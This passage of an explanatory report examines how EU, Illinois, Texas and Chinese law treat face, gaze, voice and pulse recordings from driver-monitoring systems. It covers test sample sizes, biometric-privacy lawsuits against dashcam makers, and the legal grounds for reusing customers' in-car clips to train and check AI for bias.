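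These minimums may soon apply outside Europe. The United Nations forum voted 35 to 0 to adopt a drowsiness regulation based on the EU's, alongside its distraction regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026). The small test samples probably carried over with the rest of the EU rules.

Euro NCAP's own laboratory checks don't cover a much wider range of people. Palao and colleagues describe the test driver as a qualified member of the laboratory's staff whose characteristics fall within the permitted ranges. For each warning or intervention test, the driver wears one randomly chosen accessory. The laboratory also drives every car on public roads and notes irrelevant warnings, and Euro NCAP can withhold points if drivers are likely to find a feature unacceptable. The road drive should catch a system that irritates the tester, but it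 would miss one that irritates only people with certain kinds of eyes, unless the tester happened to be one of them.

### Companies may have better evidence than they must show

Judging the industry by these minimums alone would be unfair. Euro NCAP says its figures for detection and false alarms are "indicative only and NOT a pass criteria", and it calls its participant numbers indicative too. A manufacturer may submit results from hundreds of people. Suppliers also sell the same software to several carmakers and can test it on much larger datasets than one model's dossier would need. The people Deans and colleagues interviewed described large-scale data analysis and trials by clients as common practice.

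But nobody outside the companies can check how good those collections are. Suppliers mostly validate their own systems, and Deans and colleagues found no published evaluation that used a standardised accuracy test on a system already on the market. Even a large collection may include only a handful of people with a rare trait, and their recordings may have been used for training rather than testing. Suppliers told the researchers that making systems work for all drivers is still hard, and some wanted independent testing.

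Carmakers could settle much of this by publishing a table that gives, for each group, the number of people tested, the number for whom the system failed and the hours driven without a false alarm. They could do this without releasing images of anyone's face, although they might need to merge very small groups so that nobody could recognise a participant.

### Privacy law explains only part of the gap

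Safety advocates are sometimes right to blame privacy law for a shortage of evidence, because the closed-loop rule stops developers from collecting clips when the two mandatory warnings go wrong in customers' cars. But the rule is not the reason an official test needs only one driver or ten.

EU law expects manufacturers to record people for testing. Under the drowsiness regulation, manufacturers may have at least three sleep experts judge drowsiness from video of the participants. The technical service, which carries out checks for the approval authority, may ask to review the full raw data from test drives it chooses. Neither would be possible if the manufacturer had to delete all the data immediately.

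The GDPR still makes such studies harder, partly because participants can withdraw their consent. A larger sample partly solves this problem. If one person withdraws from a group of two, the developer may lose half its evidence about that group, but one withdrawal would matter far less in a group of 59.

The European Commission gives other reasons for its modest requirements: drivers and their seating positions vary a great deal, the technology was relatively immature, and experience with systems on the market was limited. It therefore set requirements that it considered realistic and attainable. TRL's *Technical support to assess upgrades necessary to advanced driver distraction warning systems*, a study that produced draft text for the rules, likewise aimed at minimum standards that left manufacturers free to choose their designs. Euro NCAP, by contrast, treats the diversity of drivers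 as a reason to require more of the systems.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2023), a road-safety campaign group, thought the Commission's draft distraction rule was too cautious. It wrote to the Commission that the draft allowed up to six seconds of distraction at urban speeds, although glances of more than two seconds are linked to a doubling of crash risk. Some suppliers had told ETSC that the draft reflected the technology of years earlier. ETSC blamed a lack of political will and the argument that rules should match what is already common on the market. It didn't ask for larger or more varied test samples, so its letter is evidence of low ambition in general, not of a dispute about whom to test.

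Palao and colleagues explain that Euro NCAP chose dossiers and spot checks because its test programme could not fit the full number of test cases across enough people and conditions. Drowsiness is especially difficult to test because a sleepy participant on a real road needs a safety backup, such as a second driver with duplicate pedals, and must stop driving once the backup has stepped in. None of these sources gives the cost of a larger study, but 177 participants would be a modest number for a product that goes into millions of cars.

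Privacy law becomes the main obstacle only for faults too rare for volunteer studies to catch. Such studies can still check Euro NCAP's strictest false-alarm figure, since a hundred volunteers each driving an hour a day would complete 3,000 hours in a month.

The Commission could improve testing without changing the closed-loop rule by requiring a minimum number of participants from each group and asking manufacturers to publish the results. The further requirements it plans to adopt by July 2027 would also cover drivers who turn to look behind, but its plans don't include larger or more varied test samples.

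## When a face, voice or pulse recording counts as biometric or health data

Before recording 59 people from every group, a developer has to determine how the law classifies the recordings. The GDPR allows ordinary personal data to be processed on any of six legal grounds. It forbids processing special-category data unless an exception also applies, which for a company recording drivers will usually mean explicit consent. In Illinois, whether each driver can sue for thousands of dollars depends on the classification. Legislators define these categories differently, so the same clip can be ordinary data in Munich and a biometric identifier in Chicago.

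### How EU law separates watching a face from recognising it

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as data that result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification. Under Article 9, biometric data become special-category data only when someone processes them to identify a person uniquely.

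An ordinary video of a driver is personal data but usually not biometric data. A set of facial measurements that could pick her out from other drivers is biometric data. If the car uses those measurements to recognise her and load her seat settings, they are special-category data as well.

The European Commission built this distinction into its rules for the distraction warning. The system must work without relying on biometric data about anyone in the vehicle, and the rules define such data in almost the same words as the GDPR. The Commission added that the system may use the car's cameras and that this requirement only forbids it to identify the person. It added this because the definition gives facial images as an example, which could seem to rule out a camera aimed at the face.

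The distinction is less secure once a developer keeps the recording. Anyone with suitable software can recognise the driver from a sharp video of their face, and only the developer's purpose keeps the video out of the special categories. If a later owner of the dataset wants to run face recognition on it, they will need explicit consent, which nobody asked the driver for when the video was recorded.

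### Ten seconds of driving under four laws

Suppose a woman is driving at night. Over ten seconds, the car films her face in infrared, computes the angle of her gaze, estimates her pulse from the video and records her saying "make it warmer". The carmaker copies all of this to its own server to train its software, but does not try to identify her.

Under the GDPR, the driver's video, gaze angles and command are personal data but not special-category data, since the carmaker isn't using them to identify her. The pulse estimate might be special-category data, because health data falls in that category whatever the purpose.

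Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, defines a "biometric identifier" as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. The list does not include pulse, and photographs are exempt. The truck drivers' *Amended Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) against the camera company Lytx quotes the act's definition of "biometric information", which is anything based on such an identifier and "used to identify an individual". The carmaker would probably argue that its video is a series of photographs, and the driver would reply that software has to scan the geometry of her face to find her eyelids. A recording of her spoken command is covered only if the software makes a voiceprint from it.

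A company that collects a listed identifier must first tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. A developer who wants to rerun an old test on new software would have to stay in touch with the participants or record new participants.

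Texas has a similar list, but the company needs consent but not a written release. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. An amendment in force since January 2026 exempts identifiers that a company uses to develop, train or evaluate AI, unless the system is used to identify a particular person. Texas's biometric statute would therefore let the carmaker train gaze software on the clip without the driver's consent, although other privacy laws may still require it.

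China's definition is the broadest. Its Personal Information Protection Law treats biometric and health information as sensitive, and its 2021 rules on automotive data treat audio, video and images from cars as sensitive too. A company generally needs the driver's separate consent for sensitive information. Under the 2021 rules, it may collect biometric features, including faces, voiceprints and heart rhythm, only when it needs them to make driving safer.

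| Law | Video and gaze angles | Voice command | Pulse estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Special-category only if the purpose is to identify her | Special-category only if the purpose is to identify her | Possibly health data |
| Illinois | Disputed; depends on whether the software scans face geometry | Covered if the software makes a voiceprint | Not listed |
| Texas | Similar to Illinois, but exempt for training AI that doesn't identify people | Same exemption | Not listed |
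| China | Sensitive | Sensitive | Sensitive |

### What Illinois courts have decided about truck cameras

Lawsuits over the disputed entry in the table have already cost camera companies several million dollars. Lytx sells the DriveCam, which films truck drivers and uses AI to detect distraction. Joshua Lewis, a driver for Maverick Transportation, sued both companies in 2021, alleging that the camera scanned his face geometry without his consent. Lytx replied that Lewis had to show that the scan was used to identify him, and that his complaint instead described software that monitors what drivers do.

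In *Memorandum and Order* (2023), Chief Judge Rosenstengel rejected this defence. BIPA's definition of biometric information includes a phrase about identifying an individual, but its definition of a biometric identifier does not, and a scan of face geometry is an identifier. The truckers' magazine Land Line reported that Judge Shah took a slightly narrower view in a suit against another haulier, HMD Trucking. On Shah's reading, the scan must be capable of identifying someone, but nobody needs to have identified the driver.

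Either reading is much stricter than Article 9 of the GDPR, which depends on why the data is processed. But these were early rulings about what drivers had to allege, and neither judge established what the cameras measured. Lytx denies that its system collects face geometry. *Each driver's payout in Lytx Illinois biometrics case*, published by FreightWaves, quotes the company as saying that the technology detects "driving behaviors, not the identity of a driver".

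No court will now settle that point for Lytx, because the company agreed to pay $4.25 million without admitting liability. *Final Approval Order* (Rosenstengel, 2025) approved the deal for people who had driven in Illinois with the system predicting distraction between October 2016 and January 2025. FreightWaves put each driver's share at about $650 to $850, which implies between 3,000 and just over 4,000 recipients after the lawyers' fees and expenses. Maverick had already paid $56,800 for the benefit of 71 people, or $800 each before any deductions, according to Mealey's *Driver AI Surveillance Data Collection Class Suit Settled With Lytx For $4.25M* (2025). The settlement also left untested the drivers' allegation that Lytx used their stored biometrics to develop new products, which is the use that matters most to AI developers.

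Samsara had a weaker argument about identification than its rival Lytx. Its cameras have an optional feature, Camera ID, that recognises which driver is at the wheel, and the *Karling v. Samsara Inc. Settlement Agreement* describes the claims as arising when customers switch it on. The complaint, attached to Samsara's *Notice of Removal* (2022), quotes the company's website as saying it relied on "facial recognition information derived from images of drivers".

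In July 2022 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Karling v. Samsara Inc* (2022). Four months later a state judge dismissed a different suit over the same feature. According to National Law Review's *DashCam Developer Insulated From BIPA Liability* (2022), this was because Samsara's contract required customers to certify that their drivers had consented in writing. Samsara later agreed to settle the federal case for $3.95 million, and a judge gave preliminary approval in June 2025, according to *$3.95M Samsara Dash Cam Settlement Ends Class Action Lawsuit* (2025). Lytx agreed to pay slightly more, though it says it does not identify anyone.

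Lawsuits have also gone ahead despite small sales and a safety purpose. Omnitracs sold or leased only 264 cameras to Illinois customers over about five years, for $2,078 in hardware revenue. It argued, among other things, that its scans were not biometric identifiers. Judge Chang let the case go ahead in 2024 in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. A year later, Chang also allowed a suit against a trucking employer, Gemini Motor Transport, and held that federal transport-safety law did not, at that stage of the case, override BIPA, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gemini Motor Trucker Advances Suit Over Driver-Monitoring System* (2025).

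### When a voice command becomes a voiceprint

Cerence, which makes voice-recognition software for cars, faces a similar claim about speech. Biometric Update's *Voiceprint BIPA case filed against Cerence* reports that a man and a minor sued after riding in a car whose software, they say, recorded and analysed their voices. A release signed by the car's buyer would not cover the child.

The best defence is to distinguish speech recognition from speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. McDonald's made this argument about an AI system that took drive-through orders, according to its law firm, Jones Day (*McDonald's obtains dismissal after moving for summary judgment on BIPA claims*, 2023). The parties then agreed to drop the case, so no judge ruled on the argument.

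A company's defence that it doesn't use voice data to identify people may fail if the stored data could reveal the speaker. In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms*, a federal court in California refused to end a voiceprint case before trial. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, concludes that companies run a real litigation risk if they process voice data in ways that could identify people, even if they never do so. A company whose in-car assistant only turns speech into text has a stronger position, provided that the assistant doesn't also keep a numerical profile of each voice.

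### Data that never leave the car

The same camera seems to carry far less legal risk in Illinois if the manufacturer can't access the data. Kathleen deGrasse sued Hyundai over the infrared driver camera in the Santa Fe she bought in 2024. Judge Kennelly, in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, dismissed the case in May 2025 because her complaint alleged only that a dealer could retrieve the data, not that Hyundai had ever accessed it. He did not decide whether the camera's measurements were biometric identifiers.

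DeGrasse appealed. Bloomberg Government's *Hyundai Biometric Privacy Case Meets Skeptical Seventh Circuit* (2026) reported that her lawyer faced tough questions at the February hearing. One judge suggested that Illinois's highest court might need to answer the legal question (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. May Seek Ill. Justices' Input In Hyundai BIPA Row*).

In August 2026 the same appeals court ruled on Samsung phones that group photographs by face. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, Judge Lee (2026) held that a company possesses or collects biometric data under BIPA only if it has some control over the data. The court compared Samsung to the maker of a camera lucida, a prism that helps artists trace a face, who has no control over the finished portraits. It assumed, without deciding, that the phone's face templates were biometric.

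A driver's lawyer could argue that cars differ from phones because a driver camera comes on by itself, whereas the court noted that nobody had forced Samsung's customers to photograph faces. When deGrasse switched off her camera, she found that this also disabled the cruise control. But deGrasse would still have to show that Hyundai controlled the data. The ruling binds only federal courts in the region, and the judges were predicting how Illinois's own courts would read the statute.

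Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) advises companies to keep biometric data on the device and to have no way of accessing it. A carmaker that copies a clip to its own server for training, as in the ten-second example, loses the defence that the data stayed on the device.

The damages a company risks depend heavily on how many people it records. BIPA allows $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Under the older reading, each scan could count separately, so a driver scanned once on each of 250 working days could have claimed $250,000 for negligence. A 2024 amendment allows "at most, one recovery" per person for repeated collection, as quoted in Reed Smith's *Seventh Circuit confirms retroactive application of BIPA's 2024 amendment*. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under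 BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that in April 2026 the Seventh Circuit appeals court applied this limit to suits already pending when the amendment passed.

At the rate for negligent violations, a developer who failed to get the required signatures from 177 volunteers would now risk $177,000, and a carmaker that failed to get them from a million customers would risk $1 billion. Voice assistants can realistically reach that scale. An Illinois court has certified a class of Apple Siri users that Duane Morris expects to number in the millions (*Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class*, 2026). BIPA is therefore a minor obstacle to a volunteer study but a serious one to collecting clips from customers.

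### When a pulse or a drowsy face reveals illness or an offence

The GDPR defines health data as personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. In 2015 the EU's data-protection authorities considered that a single unremarkable pulse reading, without the person's age or sex, does not normally reveal anything about their health, but that readings over time may. A car that discards each pulse estimate after a few seconds is therefore less likely to be processing health data than one that builds up a baseline for each driver, although the baseline would make the system more accurate.

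Drowsiness is harder to classify. A single warning is weak evidence of illness, because anyone can be tired after a night shift, but a month of warnings at ten in the morning might point to a sleep disorder. The EU's Court of Justice has read the definition of health data broadly. It held in 2024 that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data, even though the customer may be buying them for someone else. A developer who labels clips with sleepiness scores would be wise to assume that the collection as a whole contains health data.

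Systems that look for drunkenness raise questions about both health data and criminal-offence data. Washington points out that the signs a camera uses to infer intoxication can also come from sleepiness or certain medical conditions. A file marked "impaired" may therefore record an illness, an offence or neither. Article 10 of the GDPR restricts the processing of data about criminal offences, and the Court of Justice has applied it to penalty points for traffic offences. A breath reading above the legal limit in a moving car would be closer to offence data than a camera's guess, because it measures the alcohol level that the law prohibits.

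One sensor can also produce several kinds of data. Washington describes a touch sensor that measures alcohol by shining near-infrared light into the driver's finger, and notes that manufacturers can build touch sensors into existing fingerprint readers. A combined reader would identify the driver and detect whether she has been drinking.

### Fatigue, anger and the EU's workplace ban

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban matters for lorry, van and taxi drivers, whose cab is their workplace, but it doesn't cover private trips in a person's own car.

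The ban does not cover fatigue detection because fatigue is not an emotion under the Act. The recitals, which are explanatory notes at the start of the law, list fatigue, like pain, as a physical state. They give the example of systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents.

A system that detects anger or frustration in a delivery driver's voice would need the safety exception. The European Commission interprets that exception narrowly in its guidelines, so general monitoring of workers' stress does not qualify. A fleet operator might be able to justify a system that calms an enraged driver on the spot, but would struggle to justify a weekly chart of each driver's moods.

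The AI Act's definition of biometric data resembles the GDPR's but leaves out the words about unique identification. Measurements of a driver's face can therefore count as biometric data under the AI Act when they do not under the GDPR, and a company can't escape the AI Act's ban by showing that its software doesn't recognise anyone.

### Whether gaze and driving style identify people

Experiments suggest that gaze angles, or pedal and steering signals, can identify people, at least within a limited group. Developers sometimes assume otherwise and propose to delete the video and keep only this data.

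Enev, Takakuwa and colleagues, in *Automobile Driver Fingerprinting* (2016), had 15 people drive the same car around a loop of about 50 miles near Seattle. They trained software on 90 per cent of each person's driving data and used the rest to test whether it could identify the driver. With data from all the car's sensors, it identified the driver every time, compared with about one time in 15 by guessing. Less than eight minutes of training data per driver was enough for high accuracy. The test was fairly easy, with few drivers and a single car, so it is better evidence that a carmaker could tell the members of a household apart than that it could find a stranger among millions.

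Eye movements seem to carry more information. Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024), in *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR*, used recordings from 9,202 people, with the tracking quality of virtual-reality headsets. Their best model wrongly rejected fewer than 3 per cent of genuine users while accepting about one impostor in 50,000. At that rate, a search through a million drivers would produce about 20 false matches. That is too many to identify someone with confidence, but a home town or usual departure time could narrow the list to one person.

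Ten seconds of gaze angles would probably identify people less well when recorded in a car than by a headset, because a dashboard camera is much further from the eyes and a driver spends most of the time looking at the road. That difference alone does not make the data anonymous. The GDPR's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, so a long enough record of gaze or steering could become biometric data in Europe. Illinois's list of biometric identifiers includes neither, and a company there could recognise a driver by how she brakes without collecting a biometric identifier.

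## Whether recordings from customers' cars may be reused to train and test AI

Suppose a carmaker has sold a million cars in Europe with the same distraction warning. The system did well in tests with volunteers, but a few crash reports suggest that it sometimes fails to detect a driver looking down. To study these failures, the engineers want ten-second clips from customers' cars of moments when the driver's eyes were off the road and no warning came. They would use some clips to retrain the software and keep the rest to test the next version.

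EU law doesn't rule out reusing recordings from customers' cars to train and test AI, but a company needs a lawful way to save each recording, permission to take it out of the car, and a legal ground for training on it. Sorting the recordings by skin colour or health requires a further exception. Permission is the hardest of these requirements to avoid, and the company would still need it under the changes to EU data law that national governments agreed on in October 2026.

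### A second system behind the same camera

The closed-loop rule stops the distraction warning system from keeping the clip, but it may not stop another system in the same car from keeping it. The European Commission addressed this in February 2025 in its *ADDW Q&A* (2025), a set of answers to the industry's questions. In the passage that Deans and colleagues quote, the Commission says the restriction applies only to the warning system and that "it is not excluded" for other systems to use the same hardware, such as the camera, if they comply with the GDPR.

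Deans and colleagues take this to mean that one installation could run the mandatory warning as a closed loop and also supply data to a fleet-management system. This matters to haulage firms. One interviewee thought that about a third of the safety benefit of driver monitoring in lorries came from the extra data managers receive.

The Commission's answer is guidance, and a court could read the regulation more strictly. The quoted passage also leaves open whether the second system may use any data from the warning system. A cautious carmaker would assume it may not, because the warning system's gaze estimates and its output, including whether the warning sounded, are data from inside the loop. That would make missed events harder for engineers to find, since they need to know when the warning didn't sound.

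They could get round this with a separate recorder. It would take images straight from the camera, make its own estimate of the driver's gaze, and save a clip whenever it judged that the driver had been looking down for more than 3.5 seconds. Engineers would then play the clip to a copy of the warning software in the laboratory. If the software didn't react, they would have found a miss without taking any data from the warning system in the car. A regulator might still object that this follows the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose.

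The recorder also has to track drivers' eyes more accurately than the warning system does, or at least make different mistakes. If both use the same supplier's model, they will probably misread the same faces, and the recorder won't save the clips that the engineers most need.

Saving clips at random would avoid this blind spot but intrude heavily on privacy. Suppose the warning misses one event in every 100 hours of driving, or one in 36,000 ten-second clips. To find 100 misses, the engineers would need about 3.6 million random clips, or 10,000 hours of footage of people's faces. If one in ten of the recorder's clips showed a real miss, they would need only 1,000 clips. The recorder is therefore the better fit with data minimisation, perhaps with a small random sample to estimate how many misses it fails to save.

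Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a car keeps the two systems apart. Elizabeth Nolan Brown wrote in the American magazine Reason in September 2026 that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the closed-loop rule. The European Commission said in a written answer published by the European Parliament (2025) that national authorities and courts are primarily responsible for enforcing the GDPR in individual cases.

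Those authorities also apply different national laws. In *Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment*, Talus (2025), chair of the European Data Protection Board, told a member of the European Parliament that national requirements for in-car cameras make full consistency harder to reach. A design that satisfies one country's authority may not satisfy another's.

### Permission to take the clip out of the car

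When the company reads a clip saved by the recorder from the car, the ePrivacy Directive applies. According to the EDPB's June 2026 summary, a company checks the ePrivacy rules before it accesses the vehicle's data, and then the GDPR for whatever it does afterwards.

The directive covers any information stored in the car, whether or not it is personal data. Blurring the driver's face or sending gaze angles instead of video would not remove the need for consent. An engineer who copies a clip over a cable at a dealership is still reading it from the customer's equipment.

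The exception for a service that the user has explicitly requested doesn't apply to missed events, but it could apply to some false alarms. For example, a driver might press a button marked "send the last ten seconds to the manufacturer" after the car wrongly warns her for checking a mirror. She would be asking for help with a fault, and the company would need the clip to help her. Even then, the exception would cover diagnosing her problem but probably not training software for everyone else.

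The company therefore has to ask drivers for consent, and a general request to "help improve our products" is probably too vague to be valid. It would do better to tell drivers that the car may save ten seconds of video when they look away from the road, that engineers will watch the clip, how long the company will keep it, and that the company will use it only to train and test the attention warning. The Board also recommends assessing the risks to drivers early in the design and showing a clear dashboard icon whenever the car is recording sound.

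The carmaker can keep some of the people who never agreed out of its recordings. It can ask each driver separately for consent, switch the recorder off when it doesn't know whether the current driver has consented, and crop the picture to the driver's seat to leave out passengers. However, separate consent works only if the car knows who is driving. If the car recognized drivers by their faces, the company would be processing special-category data in order to ask permission to process ordinary data. It can avoid this by having drivers identify themselves on the screen or with a personal key.

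The project could still work if few customers agreed to the reuse of their recordings. In the earlier example, a million customers ran into a rare fault about 500 times a week. If one in ten agreed, the engineers would still see about 50 cases a week, far more than a volunteer study could supply.

A bigger worry is that the drivers who agree may not represent all drivers. If older drivers refused three times as often as younger ones, the clips would be a poor guide to how often the system fails overall. The clips could still show how it fails for older drivers if enough of those drivers took part. To check whether enough did, the engineers have to count people, not clips, so they need a code that links each driver's clips. The company also needs this code if a driver withdraws consent and it has to find and delete that driver's recordings. While the clips carry such a code, the company can't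 treat them as anonymous.

### A legal ground for training on the clip

The GDPR requires a legal ground for everything the company does with the clip once it has left the car. The contract of sale is a weak ground, because the car works without the clip and the Board has long held that improving a product is not normally necessary to perform a contract with the customer. That leaves consent and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest lets a company process personal data without consent if its reasons are sound and the person's interests don't outweigh them.

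The Board explained how legitimate interest applies to AI in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's data-protection authority. A company relying on legitimate interest must pass three tests. First, its interest must be lawful, real and clearly stated. Second, the processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. Third, the company must weigh its interest against the rights of the people in the data, taking into account what they could reasonably expect.

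Our carmaker would easily pass the first test, because a warning system that misses distracted drivers is a real safety problem. Necessity is harder to show, because the company would have to explain why it needs the whole face and why volunteers can't supply the clips. It could argue that volunteers would seldom trigger the fault, but that works only for rare faults. The balance depends largely on what people expect, and few expect the manufacturer to watch them in their own car. Prominent notice, short storage and an easy way to refuse would all help the company's case.

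When the company asks for consent to read the clip, it may as well ask for consent to train on it too. The Board's guidelines on connected cars generally favour this. Companies have a reason to prefer legitimate interest, because drivers can always withdraw consent, but a company relying on legitimate interest can sometimes override their objections if it has compelling grounds. But the drivers' permission to read the clip would mean little if the company then relied on another ground to do something they hadn't agreed to.

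The opinion also covers the trained model, which can contain personal data if someone could extract details of the people in the training set, for example by querying it. The Board wants authorities to judge this case by case, and to treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of such extraction is insignificant. A gaze tracker, which takes in an image of a face and returns an angle, seems less likely to leak its training data than a chatbot or an image generator, but the company would still need tests to show this.

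If a company trains a model on unlawfully collected clips, an authority can fine it, order it to erase the clips or, in serious cases, order it to erase the model. Losing the model could harm a carmaker far more than losing the recordings, since the model may already be running in a million cars. A carmaker that buys the software from a supplier is still at risk, because the Board expects companies that use someone else's model to make appropriate checks on whether the developer obtained its data lawfully.

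The Board's opinion leaves out special-category data and whether a company may reuse data it collected for another purpose, both of which are important for cars.

### Clips that the company already holds

It would be cheaper to use recordings that already exist. Suppliers of fleet cameras hold many of them, including the clips that their analysts review. The GDPR allows reuse without a new legal ground if the new purpose is compatible with the old one, and it lists what to consider. The list covers how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which the company collected the data, how sensitive they are, what the reuse could mean for the people concerned, and whether safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation are in place. (Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes that only someone holding the key can reverse.)

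A supplier could make a reasonable case for reusing a clip to improve its fatigue detector. That purpose is closely linked to checking a fatigue alarm, and a driver loses little if an engineer sees a clip that an analyst has already watched. But the driver is an employee who may have had no real choice, the clip shows a face, and a record of confirmed fatigue may count as health data.

The argument will often fail before that balance matters, because the compatibility test doesn't apply to data that a company collected with consent. The Board takes the same view of data that a company read from a car under the ePrivacy rules, so the test could make a difference for few clips from customers' cars.

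The supplier's role may also limit its reuse of the clips. If it handles them only on the haulage firm's instructions, the firm is the controller. If the supplier then uses them to improve its own product, it becomes a controller too and needs its own legal ground. Talus's letter advises every organisation that uses in-car cameras to work out its role carefully, which matters when a camera maker, software supplier, vehicle manufacturer and haulage firm are all involved.

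The GDPR is more generous to scientific research, which it presumes to be compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply suitable safeguards. It also allows longer storage for research. Under its recitals, research includes technological development and privately funded work. A carmaker would have a good claim to this treatment if it studied cases of missed driver distraction with a university, followed a written protocol and published the results, but a poor claim if it simply added the clips to its next training run.

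The research rules ease the limits on reuse and storage, but they don't remove the need for ePrivacy consent. They may become clearer if the EU adopts the common definition of scientific research proposed in its pending package of amendments. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* lists the definition among the proposals that the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported in February 2026.

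Clips of drivers using a phone are a special problem because they can reveal a traffic offence, and the Board's view is that such data should generally not be processed outside the car. Even with the driver's consent, reuse may be unlawful, because the GDPR permits the processing of offence data only under official control or where a law authorises it. A cautious carmaker would discard clips of drivers holding a phone and keep those of drivers looking at the floor or the passenger seat.

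### Sorting clips by skin colour to find bias

To find out whether the warning misses more events in drivers with dark skin, someone has to label each clip with the driver's skin type. A label that reveals racial or ethnic origin is special-category data, even if the video is ordinary personal data. A note that the driver has one eye is also special-category data, because it is health data. A developer who checks whether the system works for everybody therefore faces more legal problems than one who ignores these traits.

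Explicit consent solves this where people are free to refuse. The AI Act offers another solution. It originally allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to use special-category data to find and correct bias. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers and users of other AI systems. Lawmakers justified the change by describing finding and correcting bias as a substantial public interest, which is one of the GDPR's grounds for exceptions for special-category data.

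The strict conditions are all in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the act. The data must be strictly necessary for finding or correcting bias, and the company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be good enough. It must pseudonymise the data, limit their reuse, control who sees them and record why it needed them. For systems outside the high-risk class, the bias must also be likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

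Some of these requirements fit driver monitoring poorly. No other party may receive or access the data, but carmakers often buy the software from a supplier, whose engineers would need the data to see where it fails. The company must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It might be able to keep a clip and delete only its skin-type label, but then it could no longer use the clip to check next year's software on the same group.

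More fundamentally, the permission doesn't seem to cover the distraction warning at all. Under Article 2(2) of the act, only a handful of the act's articles apply to AI safety components in products covered by certain older laws, and Article 4a is not one of them. Those older laws include the regulation that requires the two driver warnings. The Omnibus describes a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which fits a distraction warning well.

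A voice assistant that finds restaurants is not a safety component, so its developer may be able to use Article 4a to check whether it understands some ethnic groups worse than others, if the consequences are serious enough. Oddly, the developer of a system meant to prevent crashes apparently can't use Article 4a for a similar check. A supplier might argue that it is training a general model of human gaze that only later becomes part of a car, and Article 4a does mention models as well as systems. That argument is untested, and relying on it to build a large dataset would be risky.

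ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, draws a more optimistic conclusion. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* tells members that mobility providers can now process sensitive data under strict safeguards to remove bias from transport algorithms. This may well be right for its examples of traffic management and mobility services, but it doesn't address the exemption in Article 2(2), so a carmaker shouldn't rely on it for a driver warning.

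According to the National Law Review, the Board and the Supervisor recommended in January 2026 that the permission cover only strictly necessary processing, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. The gap matters little for consenting customers and volunteers, since a developer can ask for explicit consent to record skin type along with everything else. It matters more for employed drivers, whose consent is doubtful and whose systems still need checking for bias.

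### The plan to rewrite the GDPR for AI

A separate proposal, which the Commission presented in November 2025, would change the GDPR itself. Its AI clause would state expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. National governments explicitly opposed the clause in April 2026, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated their decision as final. The governments reversed that decision six months later. The Council of the EU, which represents them, announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

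None of this is law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, after which the institutions have to negotiate a common text. Given the reversal between April and October, a carmaker would be unwise to start collecting clips based on the current draft.

Under the Council's version, consent remains the general rule for reading data from a device, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an analysis of the text by KIberblick, a German site on AI. The Commission had wanted to move part of this rule into the GDPR, but the Council kept it in the ePrivacy Directive and added exceptions for purposes such as measuring a website's audience and keeping a device secure. The exceptions do not include training a driver-monitoring system, so our carmaker would generally still need consent. The security exception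 does not seem to help, because it concerns the security of the user's device (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) rather than the driver's attention to the road.

So the new clause would apply only after the driver had agreed to let the clip leave the car. KIberblick notes that AI developers often rely on legitimate interest already, although lawyers dispute whether they may. The clause would remove some of that doubt for clips that a company holds lawfully. People would keep the right to object.

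The Council's exception for special-category data wouldn't help with bias testing, because it covers such data only when they end up in a training set incidentally. A company that finds them must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's output and away from third parties. A developer who deliberately labels skin types would still need explicit consent or another exception.

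Another clause could make it easier to share data with suppliers. Pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a third party that can't identify the people it describes. A carmaker might therefore send a supplier coded tables of gaze angles, if the supplier couldn't trace them to anyone. Sharing video this way would be difficult, because a recognisable face identifies the driver even when the carmaker labels the recording with a code. A supplier working on the carmaker's instructions would remain subject to the GDPR in any case.

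Supporters want legal certainty and lower costs. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister speaking for the Council presidency, said the measures would reduce compliance costs and boost innovation. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, recommended both the AI clause and the exception for incidental special-category data when the governments still opposed them.

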